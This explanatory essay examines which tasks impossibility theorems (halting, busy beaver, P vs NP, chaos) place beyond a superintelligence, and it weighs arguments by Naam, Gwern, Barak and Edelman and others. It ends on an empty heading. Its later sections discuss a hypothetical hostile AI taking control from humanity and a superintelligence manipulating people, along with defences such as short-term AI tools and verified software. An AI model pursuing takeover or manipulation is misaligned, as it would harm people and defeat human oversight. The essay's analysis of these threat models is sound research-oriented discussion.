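# Which Tasks Impossibility Theorems Place Beyond Any Superintelligence

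## What an impossibility theorem rules out

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method can deliver a stated guarantee on a stated task within a stated model. Such theorems exist in computer science, information theory and the study of dynamical systems. Some rule a task out altogether. Others are lower bounds, which show that every method for a task needs at least a given amount of time, memory, communication or data. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) classed both kinds as impossibility results and counted more than 100 in distributed computing, the study of computers that work together over a network or a shared memory.

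Impossibility theorems matter to the debate about advanced AI because they cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet. If a theorem forbids a task, more intelligence will not help. It is hard to work out which tasks the theorems forbid, because the task in the proof is often stricter than the one people want done.

A superintelligence is an AI far beyond the best humans at almost every cognitive task but still subject to the laws of physics. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses the most generous definition, which allows arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of compute, memory and bandwidth, within those laws. This definition suits a study of limits because whatever such a system cannot do, no weaker system can do either.

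### Model, task and guarantee

Lynch's survey opens with a small result that shows how these theorems work. Two programs share a resource, such as a printer, and must never use it at the same time. They coordinate through a single shared variable, which either program can read and rewrite in one uninterruptible step. Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard proved that a variable with only two possible values is not enough if the scheme must also treat both programs fairly. The best scheme they could find used three values.

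The theorem has three parts. The model sets out what the agents may do and what they have to work with (here, one two-valued variable and the uninterruptible step). The task is to share the printer. The guarantee is that the programs never collide, never get stuck and always share the printer fairly, whatever order their steps occur in. Lynch separates only the allowed implementations from the conditions for correctness. It helps to split those conditions into task and guarantee because the guarantee is often the part that can be given up with the least loss.

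Changing any part of the problem can change the answer. Without the fairness requirement, a shared variable with two values is enough. If the programs can only read or write in separate steps, one shared variable is never enough, however many values it holds. Every way around an impossibility theorem leaves the proof intact and relaxes something in the model, the task or the guarantee. For example, the FLP theorem shows that a group of computers cannot be guaranteed to reach agreement when messages can take unlimited time and one computer may crash. But Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) points out that solutions exist when the timing is synchronous.

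Lynch remarks that engineers who learn that their goal is provably impossible mostly carry on, and that they may be willing to settle for a system that works with "sufficiently high probability". She also says that before she had a proof, her own guesses about which way a result would go were wrong about half the time. She and her colleagues once expected that fair sharing among n programs would need about n values, but while trying to prove it they found a scheme that needed only about half as many.

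### The halting theorem

The best-known impossibility theorem concerns programs that analyse other programs. The halting problem is the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. The halting theorem rules out any program that does this correctly in all cases.

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual proof that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a program H solves it. Then H can be used to build another program, Q, which takes the text of any program P as input. Q runs H to find out whether P would halt when given its own text. If H answers yes, Q loops forever, and if H answers no, Q halts. If Q halts when given its own text, H must have answered yes, so Q loops forever. If Q does not halt, H must have answered no, so Q halts. Both cases are contradictions,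 so H cannot exist.

(Textbooks usually credit Alan Turing's paper of 1936. Hamkins and Nenu find neither the problem nor this argument there, though Turing did prove closely related results. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952 and Martin Davis supplied the name in 1958.)

The proof does not depend on how fast H runs, how much memory it has or how cleverly its designer wrote it. The theorem therefore also covers a superintelligence, provided that a computer could in principle carry out its reasoning. Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to any non-trivial question about a program's behaviour. In Christopher Strachey's 1965 wording, which egdaylight quotes in a blog post on the argument, no program can examine "any other program" and tell "in every case" whether it will terminate. But the halting theorem does not rule out a program that can tell in only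 some cases.

The busy beaver problem is an unusually exact example of what an impossibility theorem rules out. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules, and its number of "states" measures the size of that table. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol machine takes before halting, among those that halt when started on a blank tape. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n. If one did, we could decide whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps and checking whether it had stopped, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

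Some individual values of the uncomputable Busy Beaver function can still be proved. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. Their proof, which a computer checked line by line, determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. All but thirteen were settled by "deciders", programs that each recognise some family of machines. A typical decider looks for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and cannot be left under the machine's rules. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. The remaining thirteen machines needed individual proofs; one of them enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), in *Turing machines deciders, part I*, describe further deciders, with three possible outputs: HALT, NONHALT and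 UNKNOWN. Such deciders are possible because they can return UNKNOWN and so do not have to determine whether every machine halts.

Experts had not expected this. Tibor Radó, who invented the problem, wrote in 1963 that the case of four states seemed "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady, who later solved that case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five states.

Deciding which six-state machines halt is hard. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page, 608 machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once, even though AI had helped a good deal with the later ones. Whether one of them, Antihydra, halts depends on a number-theory question of a notoriously difficult kind. Probabilistic arguments can still provide a weaker guarantee than proof. They indicate that Antihydra almost certainly never halts, and they point with similar confidence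 to either halting or not halting for all but one of the machines that the wiki classes with it.

Larger machines can encode famous mathematical problems. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis in November 2026, which means that the machine runs for ever. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, this machine also runs for ever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove that it does. A reasoner who wants to determine S(748) therefore needs stronger axioms. This is a real limit, though it is hard to think of a practical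 task, such as designing a bridge or writing a business plan, that depends on it.

### Growth rates, P and NP

No amount of computing power solves the halting problem in general. Most of the theorems that bear on design and planning instead concern how long a computer needs for tasks it can eventually finish. Complexity theorists measure this by how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the input. Polynomial growth, such as n^2 or n^3, is usually manageable, but exponential growth, such as 2^n, soon requires too many steps to be practical.

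3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a logical formula built from three-variable clauses, such as "A or B or not C". Brute force, the crudest method, tries every combination. With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and a machine that tests 10^18 of them a second needs about 40,000 years. A machine a million times faster finishes in about fifteen days, but adding 20 variables brings its time back to about 40,000 years, because 2^20 is roughly a million. With a method that took n^3 steps for an input of size n, the same increase in speed would allow inputs 100 times as large in the same time.

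These figures describe one method and are not a lower bound on the problem. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, was disproved in October 2026.

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because an algorithm can check a proposed assignment by going through the clauses and confirming that each one is true. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is still an open question, known as P versus NP.

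A reduction translates instances of one problem into instances of another. Suppose a college must fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once. Each exam gets three variables, one for each slot. One clause per exam requires it to take place in at least one slot, and further clauses forbid two clashing exams from sharing a slot. Together the clauses form a 3-SAT formula, so a fast method for 3-SAT would produce the timetable. This shows only that timetabling is no harder than 3-SAT. Showing that timetabling is hard requires a translation in the opposite direction, from arbitrary 3-SAT formulas into timetabling problems. That translation exists too, so a fast general method for either problem yields one for the other.

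A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast general method for it would imply P = NP. Scientific American's *Is All Math Solvable?* reports that such reductions link more than 1,000 problems. A fast algorithm for Sudoku puzzles of any size would also break the encryption that protects digital commerce.

### Worst case and typical case

NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. The inputs that arise in practice may be far easier. A college's timetable, for example, has departments, year groups and popular combinations of subjects, and a program can exploit that structure. A planner with good heuristics, which are methods that usually work well but carry no guarantee for every input, may never meet an instance on which they fail.

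In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argues that AI and other advances in computing have already delivered most of the good things people hoped for from P = NP, while the mathematical conjecture remains open. If he is right, a proof of P ≠ NP would take away very little of what those systems now do. It would confirm that every fast method fails on some inputs, but not that those inputs are likely to come up in practice. The worst case matters much more when an opponent chooses the inputs, because the opponent has a reason to look for hard ones.

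A method can also use randomness. Another post by Fortnow, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), compares two tasks that look alike. Deciding whether any input makes a two-layer circuit of AND and OR gates output "true" is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. For a modest circuit of additions and multiplications, the corresponding task is to decide whether it computes anything other than zero. This is easy to test with random inputs, because unless the circuit computes zero everywhere, its output will almost never be zero. The test works on hard and easy circuits alike. It can be wrong, but a few repetitions make the chance of error negligible.

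### What the proofs rest on

Some impossibility theorems are unconditional, meaning that they need no unproved assumption. Examples are the halting theorem and VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in November 2026. VP ≠ VNP concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. Determinants are easy to compute. For the permanent of an n-by-n table, Anthropic's proof shows that any circuit of additions and multiplications needs at least 2^((log n)^(4/3)) operations, up to a constant in the exponent, which grows faster than any polynomial in n.

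That theorem is a landmark in mathematics but a weak constraint on any actual machine. With the constant set to one and logarithms to base two, the bound for a 100 by 100 table is about 6,000 operations, fewer than the table has entries. The best known method, Aaronson notes, takes roughly 2^n operations, so the theorem does not rule out a much faster algorithm. It also applies only to a restricted model. Computational Complexity states that it does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply.

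Conditional results hold only if some unproved assumption is true. For example, a problem can be proven NP-hard, but it follows that no fast general method exists for it only if P ≠ NP. Almost everyone in the field believes that P ≠ NP, but a proof that P = NP would remove the basis for that conclusion. The halting theorem doesn't depend on an unproved assumption of this kind.

Physical limits depend on laws of nature as well as on mathematics. Heninger and Johnson's case against perfect forecasting, for example, combines the mathematics of chaos with the uncertainty that quantum mechanics imposes on any measurement. Physics is also why lower bounds on computation constrain a superintelligence. A task that needs 2^300 steps would be no obstacle to a mind with unlimited computing power, but a superintelligence must build its computers out of matter and run them on a finite supply of energy.

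Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, compiled an earlier catalogue, with more than forty entries, and sorted it differently. One of their axes is the domain: symbolic for formal mathematical models, data for systems that learn from observation. The other is the mechanism that produces the impossibility, and it has five categories:

| Mechanism | Source of the impossibility | Example |
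|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Proof and computation cannot reach every truth | The halting theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Hidden states that no output reveals |
| Induction | Finite experience fits many models | "No free lunch" theorems on learning |
| Trade-offs | Desirable properties conflict | Arrow's theorem on voting |
| Intractability | The resources run out | Complexity-theoretic lower bounds |

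The catalogue marks several of its entries as unproven and describes some theorems as too specific, or too dependent on hidden assumptions, to apply widely. It covers physical limits on computation only briefly, treating them as too loose or too specialised to detail. Its main conclusion is that deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of safety, but probabilistic guarantees remain attainable.

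That conclusion fits the deductive results better than it fits indistinguishability. Someone who cannot prove that a program halts may still have very good reason to bet that it does. But if two states of the world produce exactly the same observations, thinking more about those observations will not distinguish the states, and the odds between them can only come from what the reasoner already believed. Even a superintelligence would have to make a new measurement to do better.

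## The case that theorems put low ceilings on superintelligence

Some writers argue from theorems like these that a superintelligence would be only modestly better than people at several important tasks: designing better AIs, making predictions, persuading people and planning long-range strategy. Some add that the theorems on distributed agreement would still apply to many copies of one AI. Some of these arguments depend on the theorems much more than others do.

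### Designing a better mind

The novelist Ramez Naam made a version of the argument in two blog posts around February 2014. He argued against the "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still, until within days or weeks the result is far beyond human understanding. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes both posts at length to rebut them.

Naam starts from computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet chemists still find molecules hard to model, because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even the fastest methods, which are also the least accurate, scale as N², so doubling the system's size quadruples the work.

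Naam suspects that designing minds is a problem of this kind. He writes that if the problem scales as N², an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI "only 70% as intelligent as itself".

The figure seems to come from the following calculation. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work, and that a designer's output of work is proportional to its intelligence. The team has an intelligence of 1 and the AI has 2. The AI does 2 units of work, which is enough for a mind of √2, or about 1.41, and that is 70% of the AI's intelligence. But by the same calculation the team did 1 unit of work and could only have built a mind of 1, which contradicts the premise that it built a mind of 2. To build that mind, the team must have done 4 units of work. The AI then does 8 units in the same time, so its successor has an intelligence of √8, or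 about 2.83, which is 141% of the AI's.

Naam's conclusion survives the correction, because the gains still shrink. His second post presents a chart by a reader, Paul Baumbart, which starts from a mind of 1 that can create a mind of 2 and varies the difficulty of going further. Under "almost any non-linear difficulty", Naam reports, growth levels off. The same sum gives these figures if every generation has equal time and hardware:

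| Generation | Work grows as I | Work grows as I² | Work grows as e^I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 4 | 2.83 | 2.69 |
| Third AI | 8 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| Fourth AI | 16 | 3.67 | 3.10 |
| Limit | None | 4 | 3.15 |

No theorem settles which column is right. Nobody has proved a lower bound on the work of designing a mind, and it isn't clear what units of intelligence such a bound would use. Naam bases his scaling on analogies with chemistry and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities). A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* comes closer to a theorem. Designing circuits and managing a computer's memory both involve NP-hard problems, so if P ≠ NP "in a strong sense", an AI that redesigns its own hardware and software may soon run into diminishing returns.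 The argument depends on that condition, and AI systems refuted the best-known strong form of P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026.

Other writers treat the question as empirical. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes a loop in which better software supports more software research. If the returns to that research are above a certain threshold, each doubling comes faster than the last. Otherwise, the loop fizzles out. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, the novelist Hertling (2014) disagrees with Naam about most things but accepts that there will be no hard takeoff, and adds a practical reason. If an AI tries 1,000 improvements to itself, each needs 12 hours of training and testing, and its hardware can handle only one at a time, a single round takes 1.4 years.

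Gwern groups Naam with Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, but Myhrvold's claim is milder and concerns jobs. In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future*, he writes that theorists have proved some problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can push back that boundary will have work, "at least for now". The theorems give him less support than he suggests, since a problem that is hard for every method is hard for mathematicians too. His historical evidence is better, since NASA now employs far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it had human "computers" in the 1960s, even though machines took over the arithmetic.

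### Tasks with little headroom

Heninger and Johnson do start from a theorem. They ask how much "headroom" there is above human performance on a given task, which they think can be small for two reasons. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child. Or the task may have a "low ceiling", meaning it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

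Their hard tasks involve predicting chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially until a forecast is worthless. They chose prediction because a superintelligence would seem to have an unusually large advantage there, which makes a limit more surprising. They say that if a system is provably chaotic, the low ceiling on predicting it is provable too. They also think that there are "undoubtedly many tasks" with ample room for better performance.

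*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reaches a much broader conclusion, that machines with vastly more computing power may be only marginally more intelligent than people. It treats prediction and planning as the whole purpose of intelligence, and it argues from both chaos and the way possible futures multiply. It tests the effect of multiplying futures with the chess program Stockfish, which played 100 games against itself, each stopped after 20 moves. Stockfish then searched for the best next move, repeatedly doubling the size of the search. Its choices were compared with the three best moves from a search of about 17 billion positions. Stockfish was as likely to pick the best move after 8 million positions as after a billion. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling changed its choice only 5% of the time.

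This is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it looks. The experiment compared Stockfish's moves with those from a deeper search by Stockfish itself, so it measures how soon the program's choice of move stops changing, not how close its play is to perfect. The same paper reports that AlphaZero, which uses a neural network to judge positions, "crushed" Stockfish over 1,000 games. Chess play could still improve a lot, and more search was a poor way to improve it. The paper also acknowledges that a player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games.

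Heninger and Johnson extend their argument to persuasion. Manipulating someone is easier if you can predict how they will respond to what you show or tell them. If a superintelligence cannot always predict this, it will have a harder time gaining "precise, long-term control" over a person.

The mathematics of chaos doesn't prove that people are hard to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some circumstances but not others, and nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny uncertainties into differences in behaviour. Heninger and Johnson think it "likely" that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but they say only that this "might" make people harder to manipulate. Their conclusion is also about precise control, and someone can win an election by shifting enough votes, without predicting how any particular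 voter will respond.

### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that an AI will one day far outperform everyone now alive across many fields. They doubt that this would let it take control from humanity, because it would have to beat people who by then will have powerful AI tools of their own.

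They distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal leads to a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a mix of stocks to hold for the next week. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over a decade or a country's GDP over a generation, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. Taking over the world is a long-term goal in this sense.

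(The distinction fits some occupations badly. Barak and Edelman put scientists on the short-term side and chief executives on the long-term side. A reader replied under the essay that Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, was not obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Many companies, the reader added, are more concerned with the next quarter.)

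Barak and Edelman's central claim is that skill at processing information helps less as the forecasting horizon lengthens. Forecast error grows with the horizon until it levels off at the error of a simple rule of thumb. Before that point, a sophisticated model can beat a crude one by a wide margin, but beyond it the two do about equally well. Weather forecasts follow this pattern, and Barak and Edelman think macroeconomic forecasts do too.

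If they are right, an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. An AI that only advises might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and managers could follow the reasoning and then check the market share. An AI chief executive's advantage would come from finding strategies that have no such explanation. Barak and Edelman compare these strategies to a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves can justify, and the company would have to follow one blindly for years. They see little or no evidence that such strategies work in a world much less predictable than chess, and they doubt that a sensible board would agree to one.

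They are also sceptical about superhuman persuasion, but offer only the comparison that being cleverer than a dog doesn't help much in getting it to give up a bone.

### The Swedish scores

Barak and Edelman also look at which people end up in charge. They take their figures from Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017). *Who Becomes a Politician?* matched Swedish men's occupations in 2011 with their results on army tests, which about 90% of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 took, usually at 18. The results included a cognitive score and a leadership score, which psychologists assigned after an interview. Both scores run from 1 to 9. The average cognitive score for all men was 5.1, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Barak and Edelman reproduce the cognitive scores and earnings but leave out the leadership scores.

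| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Earnings (thousand kronor a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Political scientists (academic) | 6.8 | 5.8 | 513 |
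| Economists (academic) | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, chief executives and political leaders would come from the top 0.1% on tests like this. Such people would average close to 9, but the heads of the largest firms average 6.7. That is below the average for doctors, who earn a third as much. Science Norway reports a similar finding from another study of Swedish chief executives, who were in the top 5% on a combination of abilities but were not a "cognitive elite".

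The same figures contain some evidence against the argument. Among chief executives, the cognitive score rises steadily with the size of the firm. In politics, it rises from 5.5 for unsuccessful council candidates to 6.4 for members of parliament. So bigger jobs tend to go to people with higher scores, even where the horizon is long. The leadership score, on which the heads of large firms come top, covers perseverance, initiative and tolerance of stress, and it's not obvious that an AI would lack these. The largest problem is that differences of one or two standard deviations among young men are weak evidence about what a mind far outside the human range could do.

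### Why people with AI tools might hold their own

Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm staffed entirely by AI. Both have superhuman engineers, so the all-AI firm's only advantage is its chief executive, whose job is the one where extra intelligence helps least. They expect a hostile AI with long-term goals to have a similarly limited advantage over humans equipped with short-term AI.

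This works only if short-term AI is about as powerful as the hostile system in the areas that matter. Barak and Edelman give two reasons why it could be. First, researchers may be able to extract useful short-term components from a long-term system, as they have begun to do with other neural networks. Second, checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so even a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simple verifier, much as undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover. People could also use short-term AI to prove that far more software is secure, which would keep a hostile AI out without the need to outwit it.

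Barak and Edelman say at the start that their claims are "not mathematically proven facts". A footnote adds that the real-life systems they call chaotic may not meet all the formal requirements. They therefore take a pattern from the theorems about chaos and assume that companies, economies and conflicts follow it.

Barak and Edelman come closest to a derivation when they discuss reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for good results. If the reward comes only at the end of a long series of actions, and each action has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of a useful signal falls exponentially with the length of the series. With a 1% risk at each step, 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 0.004% get through 1,000. The calculation is sound on those assumptions, but it limits only one way of training a planner. An AI that gets rewards along the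 way, or learns to plan by another method, can avoid the limit. Barak and Edelman were also writing in the era of GPT-3, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games.

They suggest testing their view by measuring how noise and unpredictability affect reinforcement learning in models of different complexity. If the more complex models lost their lead as noise increased, that would support the claim of diminishing returns, but if they kept it, the analogy with weather forecasting would look much weaker.

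## The case that the theorems seldom bind

People on the other side of this debate accept all of the theorems but doubt that they reveal much about how a superintelligence would compare with people. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* takes the most extreme position, that computational complexity theory has nothing practical to say about the limits of AI or human abilities. Even if no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, a superintelligence will never have to solve them all. It will have one factory to schedule or one molecule to design, and it may be able to exploit a regularity in that case, settle for a good approximation or find a plan that avoids the problem.

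The fullest version of this view is Gwern's. Before he attacks the complexity argument, he fills in the steps that Naam and Myhrvold left out:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the inputs are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger inputs than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger inputs brings only slightly greater rewards.
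5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

The argument's five premises are supposed to imply that AIs would change little, whether individually or all together. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but calls every premise "either questionable or false". One false premise is enough to break the argument, though its conclusion could still be true.

### Ways round a hardness result

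Myhrvold's own examples count against his argument. He mentions chess and Go as games that AI has mastered, yet playing Go perfectly on boards of any size is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Programs beat the best human players because they only need to play better than people on a board of one size.

A proof that a task is NP-hard concerns methods that are exact, fully general and reliable on the worst input. Gwern lists what an agent can do if it doesn't need all of that:

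| Way round | Example |
|---|---|
| Randomise | Rerun a randomised algorithm until an error is less likely than a hardware glitch caused by a cosmic ray |
| Accept the typical case | Quicksort, a sorting method, is slow on its worst inputs but usually beats merge sort, which has the better guarantee |
| Specialise | Timsort, another sorting method, takes advantage of the fact that most real lists are already partly in order |
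| Approximate | Delivery firms use routes that are close to the shortest, without finding the shortest |
| Change the problem | Barcodes on a warehouse floor tell a robot where it is, so it doesn't need good vision |

He gives two more reasons why a hardness result may not limit an AI. The result may depend on an unproved assumption that turns out to be false, or on a model of computation that leaves out quantum computers. An AI may also take up problems that people would never attempt, such as working out from a photograph alone where it was taken.

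Specialising can get round even an unconditional lower bound. A list of n different items can be in n! possible orders, and each comparison between two items can at best halve the number of orders still possible. Any method that sorts by comparison therefore needs about n log n comparisons in the worst case, or about 28 billion for a billion items. But if the items are account numbers, all different and all below two billion, a program can set aside two billion slots, mark the slot for each number and then read off the marked slots in order. This takes about three billion simple steps. The theorem is still true, but it applies only to methods that sort by comparison, and this program never compares two items.

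Gwern uses these examples against the first premise, but they weaken the second more. Finding a route guaranteed to be the shortest is NP-hard, but firms can still plan good routes across large networks because they don't need that guarantee. Such workarounds are less dependable against an attacker, who can, for example, choose a list that forces Quicksort into its worst case and ties up the computer running it.

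### Speed and scale

Gwern objects to the third premise, arguing that complexity classes describe how fast the work grows and by design leave out "constant factors", such as the speed of the hardware and the quality of the code. Two agents can face the same growth and still perform very differently. Careful programming and specialised chips can bring gains of several orders of magnitude, and a powerful agent can also acquire more machines. AI already finds some of these gains. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and keep the ones that score well, made one important routine in Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

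How much speed helps depends on how quickly the number of steps grows. A millionfold gain in speed lets a brute-force search for 3-SAT handle only 20 more variables, so the third premise holds up well there. If a search takes 1.01^n steps, which is still exponential, the same gain adds nearly 1,400 variables.

Gwern also rejects Naam's assumption that the AI's computing resources are fixed. An AI that gets less from each extra unit of computation can buy more units. Its growth can also matter even if it eventually stops. If the work of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, then by the earlier calculation, successive AIs on fixed hardware level off at four times the ability of the human team that started the process.

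Gwern uses animal brains as a comparison. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a house mouse, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans now control the planet. Neuron counts are a crude measure of intelligence (elephants have three times as many as people), but the example shows that diminishing returns don't rule out a decisive lead.

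### Small advantages that compound

The fourth premise fails wherever a small difference in performance decides who wins. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent gains a lot by removing the last 1–2% of waste from its planning.

Against the fifth premise, Gwern argues that small advantages accumulate. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, had peaked at about 2882. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. Gwern treats this as its chance of winning each game and calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. (The formula counts a draw as half a win, so the true figures would be somewhat different.)

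The same thing happens within a single long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, suppose that an AI gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent and that any mistake is fatal. Its chance of completing t steps is then p^t. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives the longest task it can manage:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

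An AI that is 99% accurate at each step can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. One that is 99.9% accurate can complete about 693 steps half the time, though the improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps. The same arithmetic weakens Barak and Edelman's point about training long-term planners, because if the risk of failure at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, the share of attempts that get through 1,000 steps rises from almost none to about 37%.

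Sinha and colleagues tested how long language models could keep an accurate running total. They gave the models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then fed them words to add up. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer. The formula's assumption of constant accuracy was wrong, because models made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained errors. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

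Compounding only helps an agent that has some advantage at each step. Barak and Edelman would dispute that an AI chief executive has one, and it doesn't if its long-term decisions are no better than a rule of thumb. Luck also has fewer chances to even out in strategy than in chess, since a company gets only one attempt at the next decade, while Komodo could play Carlsen five times.

Even if each AI had only a small effect, many of them together could have a large one. A champion Go player emerges from millions of children and needs at least 15 years of training, whereas a Go program can be copied onto another computer. Gwern thinks that billions of AIs no cleverer than people would still transform society, even if they solved no larger instances of any problem than people do.

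### Better imperfect heuristics

The survey *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) argues that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computers, and plausibly human brains as well, so it doesn't show how machines differ from people. To defeat humanity, robots wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. They would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson says he thinks P ≠ NP suggests only that the robots that overtake us will also lack a general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery. He says people often misread it as meaning that computers can never replace human mathematicians.

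AlphaEvolve found a heuristic of this kind for assigning jobs to machines in a data centre, a task that resembles bin packing, a classic NP-hard problem. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the heuristic, a simple rule, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Such a rule is worth using if it beats the one it replaces, even if it isn't optimal.

### Arguments that prove too much

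Some arguments for a ceiling would, if sound, also rule out things that already exist. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". In their set-up, a learner receives examples of situations paired with human behaviour and must find a program, within a given length, that picks suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They argue that a fast learner could also solve a known intractable problem: distinguishing data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts much better than a coin toss.

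Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof covers any data a computer can generate efficiently, not just data about people. The same proof would show that learning to label photographs from ImageNet, a well-known image collection, is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do that years ago. It would even apply to telling dark pictures from bright ones. The proof does show that no single method can learn everything of this kind, but human behaviour has a lot of structure (chess players, for example, make legal moves), and a learner can be built to suit it. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human-like AI is unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

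Gwern makes a similar point with a parable about two worms, each with 302 neurons. One argues that navigating mazes is exponentially hard, so a creature with many more neurons would do only slightly better than a worm.

A critic on LessWrong raises the same objection to the argument from chaos. In simplified form, the argument is that a superintelligence is impossible because planning requires prediction, chaotic systems are common, and nobody can predict them for long. The same reasoning would show that human planners are impossible. Since the people who make the argument obviously don't believe that, the critic thinks they must be assuming that humans have already found nearly all the regularity in the world and that only chaos is left.

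This critic considers it an open question how much regularity remains. To show that little remains, someone would need an argument that did not also rule out further human progress. The argument would also have to exclude every way of avoiding or altering a chaotic system, including von Neumann's suggestion of controlling the processes we can't predict. Without such an argument, the critic sees no principled reason to assume that little remains.

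The objection works against anyone who claims that chaos makes superintelligence impossible, but Heninger and Johnson claim only that some tasks have low ceilings. Barak and Edelman can accept the substitution too, since they already think that humans are bad at long-term planning. They still need to show that people with good tools are already close to the ceiling. How close they are could easily differ between, say, weather forecasting and running a company.

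### Complexity as a guide to difficulty

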